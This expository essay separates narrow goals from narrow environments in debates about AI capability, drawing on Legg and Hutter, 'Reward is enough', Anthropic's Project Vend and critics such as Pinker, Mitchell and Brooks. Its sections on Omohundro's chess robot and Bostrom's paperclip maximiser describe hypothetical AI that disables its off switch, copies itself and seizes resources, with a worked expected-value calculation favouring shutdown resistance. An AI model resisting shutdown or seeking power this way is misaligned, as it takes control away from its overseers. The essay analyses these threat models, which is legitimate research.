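# Narrow goals and narrow environments in arguments about AI capability

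## What can "narrow" mean when it is said of an AI system?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a system narrow when it does one kind of job and its builders would have to redesign it to do another. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. A system has general capability when it is competent across many tasks and environments, including some for which nobody prepared it. People also call a task narrow, either because its goal is simple, such as winning or making a profit, or because the system acts in a small world with fixed rules and few possible actions. Chess is narrow in both ways, so anyone who reasons from chess can switch from one meaning to the other without noticing.

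Two systems can share the goal of making money while one works in a much narrower environment than the other. *High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008) derives how a dealer on an electronic stock exchange should set the prices at which it offers to buy and sell a share. A program can follow this method and do nothing else. In *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it could search the web, write to suppliers, set prices and talk with customers. Sorting the two systems by goal would group them together, though their tasks have little else in common.

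The word "probability" has caused a similar problem. According to Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap concluded that scholars who disputed its definition had two different things in mind: how far the evidence confirms a statement, and how often something happens in the long run. No broader concept covered both, so anyone who didn't specify which they meant was bound to run into difficulties. "Narrow" is a milder case because both meanings can be true of the same task, but the remedy is still to specify which one is meant.

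### World and goal written separately

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Its standard notation, the Markov decision process, gives a way to write down a task. There is a set of states $S$, the situations that can arise, and a set of actions $A$, the action space. A transition rule gives the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$:

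$$P_{ss'}(a) = P(S_{t+1}=s' \mid A_t=a,\ S_t=s)$$

A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and a discount factor sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines goals separately from the environment, which it models as a controlled Markov process $(S, A, P)$, a Markov decision process without the reward and discount factor. A goal is a set of target states, or of state-action pairs, together with a condition on when they must be reached, which can be now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by carrying out a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.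 The robot could be given a different goal without any change to the building, the machine or the engineer.

In chess, too, the positions, legal moves and opponent's replies make up a controlled Markov process, and winning is only one of the goals a person could add to it. A player might instead try to lose as fast as possible, or to keep both queens on the board for forty moves.

Most of the literature draws the line elsewhere. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) counts only the part that makes decisions as the agent. Everything else belongs to the environment, including any body, the sensors and actuators, and the reward signal. An agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task, so the reward has to be in the environment, with the other things the agent cannot simply decide.

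*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, treats the rule for giving rewards as part of the environment. The drawback is that changing only the goal counts as creating a new environment. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins, worth a dollar, if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. Suppose the game paid for wrong guesses instead. The coins and the possible guesses would be the same, but the best policy would be to guess "none" (or "two") every time, which wins three rounds out of four. If both games are written as controlled Markov processes, which leave out rewards, they have the same environment and different goals.

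When a specialist says that a system was trained in a narrow environment, this can mean that few situations arose, that the system had few sensors or few actions, or that the reward was simple. When asking what a simple goal demands, it is better to leave the scoring rule out of the environment. "Environment" then means everything the system acts on and observes, along with the rules for how those things change, and "goal" or "objective" means the rule that scores outcomes.

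### How an environment can be narrow

One measure of narrowness is the range of situations a system faces. Counting the situations can be misleading, and a more useful test is whether somebody could have listed the kinds of situation in advance. Chess has more positions than any computer could list, but they all follow from a few pages of rules, and a programmer can name in advance every feature of a position that could matter. Nobody could make such a list for an office shop. At Anthropic, staff began asking for tungsten cubes, and a trade in "specialty metal items" followed.

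A second measure is the stability of the rules, or stationarity, which means that the transition probabilities do not change over time. Richens and colleagues assume stationarity, along with a finite number of states and the possibility of getting from any state to any other. Legg and Hutter argue that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. A mathematician can always make a changing world stationary by adding the cause of the change to the state. For example, a market whose volatility jumps becomes a stationary market with one more variable. But this helps only people who know about the variable, and the problem in a real market is usually that nobody knew about it.

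A third measure is the number of actions available to the system. The dealer program sets two dials, and each can take a great many values, so it makes more sense to count independent choices than possible settings. An agent that writes messages has far more options. A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows $10^{400}$ strings of a hundred words, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the sensible ones are still too many to list. The count also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. A driving program can be described as choosing steering angles and pedal pressures, or as choosing destinations. A system with few actions may still need to know a great deal to choose well among them.

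Silver and colleagues list eleven dimensions along which environments differ. Some refine the three measures above, such as whether actions are discrete or continuous and whether the environment is stationary. Others add further distinctions, including whether the agent sees the whole state or only part of it, whether other agents are present, whether the task restarts after it ends, and whether it takes place in a simulation or in the real world. Restarts matter because they let a learner practise from the same starting position many times, which someone running a shop cannot do.

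A narrow environment has fixed rules and a limited range of situations, so a designer can program what matters in advance, or a system can learn it in advance. An open-ended environment keeps producing situations, means and obstacles that nobody listed beforehand. The difference is one of degree, and a task can be narrow on one measure and open on another.

### How a goal can be narrow

A goal is narrow when its scoring rule is short and depends on few features of the outcome. These properties usually go together, but a rule can have one without the other. An income tax schedule, for example, is long but depends mainly on one number. "Keep the kitchen clean", the goal of an imaginary robot in *Reward is enough*, is short, but the person who inspects the kitchen will consider the floor, the glasses, the smell of the drain and much else. The rule can be short because the inspector applies the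 remaining criteria without writing them down.

Profit is narrow on both counts. The rule can be stated in one line, and it depends on one quantity, the final balance. (Avellaneda and Stoikov adjust theirs for risk, so that a gamble counts for less than a sure gain of the same average size, but it still depends only on final cash, the number of shares held and their price.) The list of things that affect the balance can be long, and "generate profits" can be written without mentioning any of them. In the dealer's model there are only a handful: the random path of the share price, the rate at which orders arrive, the stock in hand and the time remaining. In the shop they included what wholesalers charged, the fridge next door where staff could get the same cola free, and how skilfully customers talked the agent into discounts.

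The formal model specifies a system's goal separately from its environment. The reward function defines the goal and may depend on only one number in the state. The transition rule, which is part of the environment, determines what affects that number. Narrowing the reward function to one number therefore doesn't by itself reduce how many things affect that number.

A rich environment does not necessarily make a task hard. Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment with intricate relations between actions and observations, in which the reward is always at its maximum whatever the agent does. Every policy is then optimal, including doing nothing. Similarly, if a shop agent is paid the same sum whether or not it sells anything, its job is trivial however complicated the office is. Legg and Hutter suggest calling a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. Difficulty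 in this sense depends on both the goal and the environment, so a person who knows only one of them cannot work it out.

A goal can also sound simple because it is described abstractly. Described abstractly enough, every reinforcement learner has the same goal, to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter compare such a learner to an animal in training, whose goal is fixed in a narrow sense (more treats) but flexible in a broad one, since the animal may have to perform a trick for a treat today and solve a puzzle for one tomorrow. The abstract description fits both a noughts-and-crosses program and an agent that runs a company, so only the rule that issues the reward can distinguish them.

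### Generality as a range of environments

Legg and Hutter proposed their framework in order to define intelligence for machines as well as people. They collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

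Here $\pi$ is the agent, modeled as a policy that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history so far. $\mu$ is an environment, which likewise assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most random strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves.

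The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. A 10-bit environment counts for about a thousandth, and a 20-bit one for about a millionth. An agent that played perfectly in a single 20-bit environment and earned nothing anywhere else would therefore score about one millionth. Deep Blue is in roughly this position, because it earns nearly the maximum reward at chess, but chess carries a small weight and the machine is useless in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, repeats the action with the best reward nine times in ten, and acts at random the tenth time. The crude learner would lose every game of chess, but it would pick up simple regularities in a vast number of environments where Deep Blue would pick up none.

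The formula does not score an agent higher for pursuing an elaborate goal. One of Legg and Hutter's sample environments rewards the agent merely for alternating between "up" and "down", and it has the same weight in the sum as any other environment of equal complexity. An agent raises its score by earning reward in more environments, so generality on this measure depends on the range of environments in which the agent succeeds.

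As the coin game illustrates, however, Legg and Hutter's environments include their rewards. Their sum therefore runs over pairs of world and goal, and the chess world appears in it once for every way of scoring chess. This means the measure cannot distinguish an agent that copes with many worlds from one that pursues many goals in a single world. A program that could steer a chess game towards any position a user named would have an enormous number of goals in one small world, and few people would call it generally intelligent.

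Critics have mostly objected to the weights. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Some weighting is necessary because no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many environments, and a different choice could rank agents differently. The definition is also hard to apply. No program can compute $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning the definition into a usable test is "not straightforward". Neither objection changes the fact that the definition makes an agent's generality depend on the range of environments in which it does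 well, not on how grand its aim is.

### Five systems

The table sets out five kinds of system by goal and by environment.

| System | What the goal scores | Range of situations | Stability of rules | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Win, draw or loss | Positions under one rule book | Fixed | A few dozen legal moves at a typical turn |
| Exchange program | Final wealth, adjusted for risk | Price, cash, shares held, time left | Fixed in the model; real markets shift | Two prices |
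| Driverless taxi | Arrival, safety, legality, comfort | Open: streets, weather, other people | Traffic law is fairly stable, behaviour less so | Steering, accelerating, braking |
| Shop-running agent | Money balance | Open: goods, suppliers, customers | Shifting | Messages, orders, prices, web searches |
| General assistant | Whatever the user asked for | Open | Shifting | Text and calls to software tools |

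The chess engine and the shop agent have about equally simple goals, but they are at opposite ends of every other column. The taxi has fewer controls than a chess player has moves, but nobody can enumerate its environment. The table omits one combination that does exist, a goal that is hard to write down in a narrow environment. An example is composing chess problems for competitions, where judges look for originality and economy. The ordinary rules for moving the pieces apply, but no one has a short rule for what makes a problem beautiful.

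### What a goal requires and what training on it produces

Distinguishing the goal from the environment allows us to state two claims that are easily confused. The requirement claim is that doing well at a given goal in a given environment requires general capability. The training claim is that training a system on that goal in that environment will produce general capability.

Silver and colleagues make a separate claim of each kind. Their requirement claim is that in environments as complex as the natural world, "any behaviour that maximises reward must necessarily exhibit those abilities" that people associate with intelligence. This claim covers any successful agent, however it came about, and they allow that such an agent might depend on algorithms that nobody has yet discovered. Their claim about learning is a conjecture that an agent that can effectively learn by trial and error to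 maximise reward would, in a rich environment, come to show general intelligence.

Either claim could be true without the other. Even if running a profitable shop takes general capability, a system that begins with random actions may never make a sale, and then training has no success to reinforce. Silver and colleagues themselves hold that learning from a long stream of experience is impossible without feedback along the way. Training might also produce more capability than the goal requires, if a broad solution were easier to find than a narrow trick that would have worked as well.

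A specialised program that does a job well refutes the requirement claim for that job, whether a machine learned the program or a person wrote it by hand. A training run that stalls is evidence against the training claim but does not bear on the requirement claim. Both claims must also specify how well the system has to perform and what people do on its behalf. An ordinary vending machine makes money without intelligence because people choose the stock, fill the slots and set the prices. The machine's environment consists of coins and buttons, even though the goal of the business is profit.

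The shop in San Francisco fits neither claim exactly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could already write letters, search for suppliers and do sums before it started running the shop. It is a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and calls software tools over many steps. It received its goal as a line of text after training, so its abilities cannot have come from pursuing profit in that shop. Such a case can show which abilities the work calls on and where a fairly general system falls short. The shop lost money, but this doesn't count against the requirement claim, because an ability can be necessary without being sufficient. Anthropic suggests that developers might later use reinforcement learning to reward sound business decisions. Even then, the model would start with most of the relevant abilities, and it would be hard to tell how many of them the goal had produced.

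## How do both sides of the dispute run the two meanings together?

Arguments about how powerful AI could become often begin with a machine that has a very simple goal. The best known is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it to warn that a superintelligent machine with a trivial goal could destroy humanity. Some sceptics reply that a machine with such a narrow goal could not be very capable. Their reply has three steps:

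1. The machine has one narrow goal.
2. Narrow systems are incapable outside their task.
3. So this machine will be limited.

"Narrow" changes meaning between steps 1 and 2. In step 1 it describes the scoring rule, which counts only paperclips. The evidence for step 2 comes from systems such as Deep Blue, which had a narrow environment as well as a narrow goal. The narrow environment is enough to explain why Deep Blue was useless outside chess.

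If "narrow" keeps one meaning throughout the argument, the conclusion follows, but at least one premise lacks support. If it refers to the goal, step 2 means that systems with simple goals are incapable outside their task. Chess programs cannot establish this, because their environments were small too. A sceptic would need examples of systems that pursued a simple goal in an open-ended environment and stayed limited because the goal was simple. If "narrow" refers to the environment, step 2 has plenty of support, but step 1 is false of the paperclip machine, which acts in the whole physical world.

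How much the phrase "outside their task" covers also depends on the task. Nearly everything is outside the task of playing chess. The price of steel and mining law, for example, have no effect on who wins, but both can affect how many paperclips a factory makes, as can a power cut, a strike or a rival's bid for the wire. A paperclip-making machine could therefore be useless at everything outside its task and still be good at metallurgy, purchasing and negotiation, because those would be part of the task.

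### Pinker on the single-minded machine

The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker has come close to making this argument. In a letter published by the blog Why Evolution Is True (2019), he wrote that a machine with only one goal would be artificial but "not in the least bit I", meaning not at all intelligent. He infers the lack of intelligence from the number of goals, without mentioning what the machine can observe or do. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that a system would be "artificially stupid" if it single-mindedly pursued one goal while being "oblivious to every other goal", such as not turning people into paperclips.

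"Oblivious" can mean either unaware or indifferent. A machine that was unaware that people object to becoming paperclips would indeed be stupid, and it would probably fail because it would not expect anyone to resist. A machine that knew about the objection but gave it no weight could know everything it needed to make paperclips. Confidence tricksters, for example, usually understand what their victims want. To show that the machine is stupid, Pinker needs it to be unaware of other goals, but having a single goal only makes it indifferent to them.

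Steven Pinker argues for linking intelligence to several goals in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is intelligence itself, not an add-on to it. But a single final goal also creates many conflicts. A shopkeeper who wants only profit has to weigh a low price, which sells more, against a high price, which earns more on each sale. The same essay defines intelligence as the ability to "deploy novel means to attain a goal" and calls goals extraneous to it. By that definition, a machine that kept finding new ways to make paperclips would be intelligent, however silly its goal.

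Pinker also describes existing programs as idiot savants, which can do little beyond the problems they were set up to solve. In one of his examples, a captioning program labelled a picture of an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac, probably because its training covered too narrow a range of situations. In another, a game-playing program fails after the slightest change in the scoring rules. That changes the goal, so the example shows that a program fitted to one goal can fail at another in the same environment, but not that it was weak at its original goal.

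Some of Pinker's other arguments don't depend on the word "narrow". He holds that a machine would have to acquire knowledge of the world one domain at a time, by testing explanations against reality, and that running an algorithm faster would not change this. He also holds that nobody would build a machine with one goal and no safeguards, since even his food processor has a safety guard. These claims about the speed of learning and the habits of engineers could be true whether or not a single-minded machine could be intelligent.

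### Sceptics who argue on other grounds

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, objects to the word "general" for reasons unrelated to simple goals. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says that evolution specialised human intelligence for survival, and that otherwise a $30 gadget couldn't beat people at chess. But he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He thinks a capable system needs a world model, which predicts what an action would do, and a procedure that searches for actions leading to a desired state. A user could give such a system one trivial target, and it would plan for that target with the same world model it uses for everything else.

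LeCun's case against an AI takeover is also compatible with a capable machine that has a simple goal. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal itself. They wrote that machines have no drive to dominate because they did not go through natural selection. This is a prediction about machines' goals. Bostrom would agree that intelligence doesn't supply goals, but would answer that a machine with no drive to dominate could still seek power to make paperclips.

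Recent disputes have mostly been about methods and vocabulary. Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both told audiences at Davos that today's large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. In a public quarrel a month earlier, Hassabis had called LeCun "just plain incorrect" about general intelligence, as The Decoder recounts in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Part of that quarrel is about words. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, urge researchers to pursue specialisation over generality. Yet they define their target as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, so the learner would have a very wide range even though its skills would be specialised.

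The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues explicitly from the environment. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he calls chess a closed world, because no unexpected piece can turn up on the board. Roads are an open world, where drivers can meet blizzards, tumbleweed and sheets of styrofoam. Human drivers handle these with general capabilities that have nothing to do with driving, and a system without those capabilities would have to be trained for each of a million rare events. Brooks is therefore a sceptic who accepts something like the requirement claim for driving, and he expects machines to struggle because the job demands so much. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his forecast that AI is not about to replace drivers worldwide, or scientists.

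The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses "narrow" to refer to a domain. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she calls it a fallacy that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She objects when people call Deep Blue or the language model GPT-3 a first step towards general AI, and cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. She thinks the missing ingredient is common sense. A summary of one of her talks, in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), describes the mistake as treating progress in a particular domain as progress towards domain-general AI. She doubts that skill in one domain carries over to others, and this doubt would apply equally to a system with a complicated goal.

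One of Mitchell's examples clearly separates goal from environment. Researchers at DeepMind had called Go one of the most challenging domains. Mitchell responds with charades, an example from the psychologist Gary Marcus. People find charades easy, but in 2021 she judged it far beyond any AI. Its goal is as simple as Go's, since the player only has to get a partner to say the right word. But nobody can list the gestures that might work, because they depend on what the partner knows, remembers and finds funny.

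### Chollet and the theorem about all possible problems

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. In an intelligence explosion, an AI designs a better AI, which designs a still better one, until machines far surpass people. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that intelligence is situational and that the environment is now a tighter bottleneck than the brain. Chollet's main argument is about environments, but in one passage he comes close to confusing a short description with a small task. He wrote that current AI is specialised in extremely narrow tasks such as playing Go, an octopus in the problem of being an octopus, and a human in the problem of being human. Calling "being human" one problem makes it sound more like Go than it is, because it has included farming, writing laws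 and flying to the Moon.

Chollet and LeCun both cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which concern performance averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program sees two tosses of a coin and has to guess the third. If all eight sequences of three tosses are equally likely, heads follows each opening pair as often as tails does, so every rule for guessing is right half the time. The same is true of longer sequences, and even a thousand heads in a row would not help the program guess the next toss.

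Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, replied that our world isn't like this. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he compares several ways of predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others. Another is Laplace's rule of succession. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it sets

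$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6 after four heads and no tails. Within a few hundred tosses, its estimate gets close to the bias of any coin whose bias stays fixed. But if the coin repeats the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on about one third for heads, while a person would notice the pattern and soon predict each toss with near certainty.

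The fixed rule, Laplace's rule and the person all have the same goal of predicting the next toss, but they differ in the range of environments where they do well. The theorems rule out a predictor that beats chance in every conceivable world, but they allow one that does well in the many kinds of world people are likely to meet. The comparison gives a reason to doubt that simple goals limit a system, since the goal stays the same while generality increases.

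### Why simple goals and small worlds have gone together

Sceptics have good reason to associate the two kinds of narrowness. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) uses Herbert Simon's notion of a well-structured problem, which has a definite test for a solution, a space of possible states and a set of moves between them. The test is part of the goal, while the states and moves are part of the environment. A programmer has to supply all three before a computer can search for a solution, because the search needs moves to try, states to compare and a test for when to stop. Engineers built winning chess programs this way, by reducing the game to searching a tree of moves and replies. Some people, including the writer Douglas Hofstadter, had expected that winning would take general intelligence.

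When a problem lacks this structure, people usually supply some before the machine starts. A hospital wants healthier patients, but its program receives an X-ray and reports whether it shows a tumour. Language models get this kind of help too. Roitblat cites a study that compared physicians with a language model's "standalone" performance at diagnosis. The researchers had spent a good deal of time refining the model's instructions, so its score depended partly on their work.

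People also narrow a system's environment while it is running. Brooks reports that remote staff helped San Francisco's driverless cars out of trouble every couple of minutes. In a chain of shops without checkouts, he reports, workers in India spent an hour or more per customer reviewing video of what the person had picked up. Robot vacuum cleaners have a handle so that their owners can rescue them. When people deal with the exceptions, the machine has to handle a much narrower environment than the street, shop or living room where it works. Brooks also recommends putting "boxes" around AI systems, meaning controls on where people use them, because he thinks the systems will otherwise be brittle.

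Anyone familiar with these systems could reasonably expect the next machine with a simple goal to be limited too. That expectation assumes engineers will keep the environment fixed along with the goal, which they don't have to do. Anthropic's office shop, for example, combined a one-line goal with an open-ended environment.

Some definitions make this association part of what "narrow" means. Online discussions of AI sometimes define narrow programs as those that pursue an exactly specified goal in a limited domain. This describes Go programs fairly, but it uses one word for both kinds of narrowness. A machine that maximised paperclips in the natural world would have an exactly specified goal but not a limited domain. Someone who still called it narrow might then assume that its domain was limited too, and that it had the limits of a Go program. Roitblat's ill-structured problems combine the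 two in a similar way, since they lack both a fixed set of moves and a goal that is easy to check. Running a shop for profit doesn't fit neatly in either of his classes, because the balance is easy to check but nobody can list the moves.

### The paperclip maximiser and its retellings

Bostrom described the paperclip machine in a 2003 essay and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the book, an AI that manages production at a factory is given the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips. Bostrom assumes that this AI is superintelligent, meaning that it far outperforms humans in nearly every domain of interest, and he discusses in other chapters how such a machine might come about. The example illustrates his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in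 principle be combined with more or less any final goal.

The goal in Bostrom's paperclip story explains what the machine does with its power. The machine would have been just as powerful if its goal had been to make staples. The trivial goal matters because of a further claim that money, energy and freedom from interference are useful for almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine would tend to seek them even if its designers had never mentioned them.

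Short retellings tend not to mention that the machine is superintelligent. A reader's comment on the website of the political writer Richard Hanania describes a maximiser that doesn't hate humans but wants to turn everything into paperclips, because its designers failed to think the goal through. This is a fair summary of why the goal might be dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect the machine to succeed. Pinker's letter in Why Evolution Is True likewise mentions a machine whose single goal is to maximise paperclips and which goes on to convert all reachable matter. A newcomer who hears only these versions could easily conclude that the goal itself makes the machine powerful, especially since "maximise" suggests a goal without limit.

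It has a limit, however, which depends on what the machine can do. If a controller on a factory bench can only bend a piece of wire or wait, even a perfect policy for maximising paperclips would do no more than bend wire until the supply ran out. Bostrom's machine has the same scoring rule, but it has far more actions available and enough information about the world to use them.

In his longer essay, Pinker does include the superintelligence and argues that the story is self-refuting. He finds it absurd that a machine could be smart enough to transmute elements yet misunderstand what its makers meant, because he considers understanding a speaker's intentions part of intelligence. This doesn't fully answer Bostrom, because a machine could work out what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they actually built into it. Pinker's point is stronger when people give a machine its goal in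 ordinary language. A language-model agent has to interpret the text that assigns its task, so interpreting it better might bring the agent's goal closer to what the user meant.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. All of this would follow from its goal of winning at chess.

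His reasoning is easiest to follow in the notation for environments and goals. Let $V(s')$ be the number of games that the robot can expect to win from state $s'$ onwards. A robot that plans ahead picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{s'} P_{ss'}(a)\,V(s')$$

Suppose the robot expects to win 100 more games if it stays on, and there is an even chance that its owner will switch it off for good tonight. Doing nothing is then worth 50 expected wins. If disabling the switch takes the time in which the robot would have won two games, that option is worth 98, and the robot will choose it. The calculation is the same if we replace wins with paperclips.

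But the robot can only make this comparison if "switched off" is one of the states it considers and if some available action affects the chance of reaching it. Deep Blue's states were chess positions and its actions were chess moves. No sequence of moves leads to a position in which someone has pulled the plug, so Deep Blue's search could never reach one, however deep it went. Increasing the value it assigned to winning would not change that. Omohundro's robot needs a wider environment that includes an off switch, other computers and people, and it needs enough knowledge to predict what they will do.

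Omohundro assumes these abilities, since his argument concerns sufficiently advanced systems that can foresee the consequences of their actions in the world. But readers may naturally picture a chess computer when they see the words "chess robot". They may then think that a wish to win is enough to produce hacking and self-defence, or dismiss the warning because chess computers have never done such things. They can reach either conclusion only by overlooking what the robot can observe and do.

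The word "goal" can mislead here too. Mitchell recalls a warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who give part of a program a name like "GOAL" and then assume it works like a human goal. She quotes Hassabis as saying that the goal of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was to beat the best human players. That is accurate if a goal is simply the rule that scores outcomes. But Omohundro's argument requires a robot that chooses actions for their predicted effect on the score. A system rewarded for winning during training may have learned good moves without representing its own future wins.

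### From superhuman play to skill in the world

People who warn about AI sometimes argue from superhuman play in a game to superhuman skill in the world. Yudkowsky makes a cautious version of this argument in his reply to Chollet. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, surpassed human play after three days of games against itself. Yudkowsky asks why anyone should suppose that the problem it solved is sharply distinct from the much more general problem that humans solve, and adds that human civilisation also taught itself by a kind of self-play. He treats AlphaGo Zero's success as a reason to expect that machines could learn general problem-solving in a comparable way, though he doesn't claim that AlphaGo Zero itself could do anything except play Go.

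The two cases differ greatly in their environments. A Go program has the exact rules, so it can simulate as many games as its computers allow and determine the winner of each with certainty. Humanity had only one world to learn from, and nobody could replay a failed harvest or speed up a decade to see how a law turned out. These differences make success at Go weak evidence that machines can learn general skills by trial and error, though they don't prove that machines can't.

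The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a more careful account, on a page titled *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* Like Legg and Hutter, the page ties generality to the range of environments in which a system does well, and it treats generality as a matter of degree. The algorithms behind AlphaGo also worked for chess and Atari video games, so they were more general than Deep Blue, but they couldn't drive to the shop and buy milk. The page recommends judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows. Goldfeder and colleagues, on the sceptical side, use almost the same standard, defining their target by what a system can learn to do.

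A high score also doesn't show how a system achieved it. Roitblat asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a draughtboard that has lost two opposite corners, both red. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one red square and one black, while the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black, so covering it is impossible. Both methods give the right answer, but a larger board would require a new search, while the colour argument would still apply. An observer who saw only the answers could not tell which solver had the more general method. Brooks raised a similar concern in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015), arguing that the mistake leads people to misjudge both the promise and the danger of AI.

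### Both arguments with the confusion removed

To repair the sceptical argument, we can replace "narrow" with a claim about environments:

1. People will prepare the machine only for a limited range of situations.
2. Systems prepared only for a limited range of situations usually fail outside it.
3. So the machine will probably be limited.

This version leaves out the goal because the argument did not depend on the goal being simple. The factual question is whether people will keep giving machines such limited preparation, and whether skills learned in one setting will keep transferring as poorly as Mitchell and Brooks describe. The long record of systems confined to narrow environments favours the sceptic. Agents that combine broad prior training with web access are a reason to doubt the sceptic's view, since their builders did not prepare them for only one task.

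Sceptics can also grant that maximising paperclips in the real world would take general capability, but deny that present methods can produce it. On this view, a machine built with those methods would fail at its goal. Brooks's argument about driving and LeCun's doubt about language models both have this form. Sceptics who argue this way accept the requirement claim and disagree with the other side about engineering.

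The warning, once repaired, runs as follows:

1. The machine has general capability and can act in an open-ended environment.
2. Its goal is simple and leaves out most of what people value.
3. Resources and continued operation help with almost any such goal.
4. So, unless something prevents it, the machine will pursue them at people's expense.

The capability is now an explicit premise that needs its own evidence, which neither the simplicity of the goal nor a championship in a closed game can provide. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task cannot justify assumptions about broad capacities beyond it. It also warns sceptics that even a system with outstanding general intelligence may sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, so a foolish mistake doesn't refute the premise either.

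For those who warn, the factual question is whether anyone will build a machine that satisfies the first premise. A simple goal could matter to the answer in two ways. If the requirement claim is true, a machine that did very well at making money in an open market, without people handling the hard parts, would show that it had general capability. If Silver and colleagues are right about learning, training a machine on a simple reward in a rich enough environment could be one way to build such a machine.

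## Does earning one reward in a complex environment call for many abilities?

Silver and colleagues, who were all at DeepMind in 2021, have made the fullest case that earning one reward in a complex environment calls for many abilities. They hypothesize that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as ways for an agent to earn as much reward as it can in its environment. Researchers had usually given each ability its own goal, such as labelling pictures for vision or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues think that an agent with one ordinary goal, such as finding food, would have to see, remember and communicate to reach it.

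The hypothesis concerns abilities that nobody chose to reward but that help the agent earn a reward for something else. It is meant to be stronger than the claim that a designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding a program for every object it identifies.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is satiation, the absence of hunger. The paper argues that to keep its hunger low, the squirrel must recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember the places and bluff rivals who might steal them. Another example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness without specifying the abilities needed to achieve it. The robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they are, predict messes from what people say, and encourage small children to make less mess.

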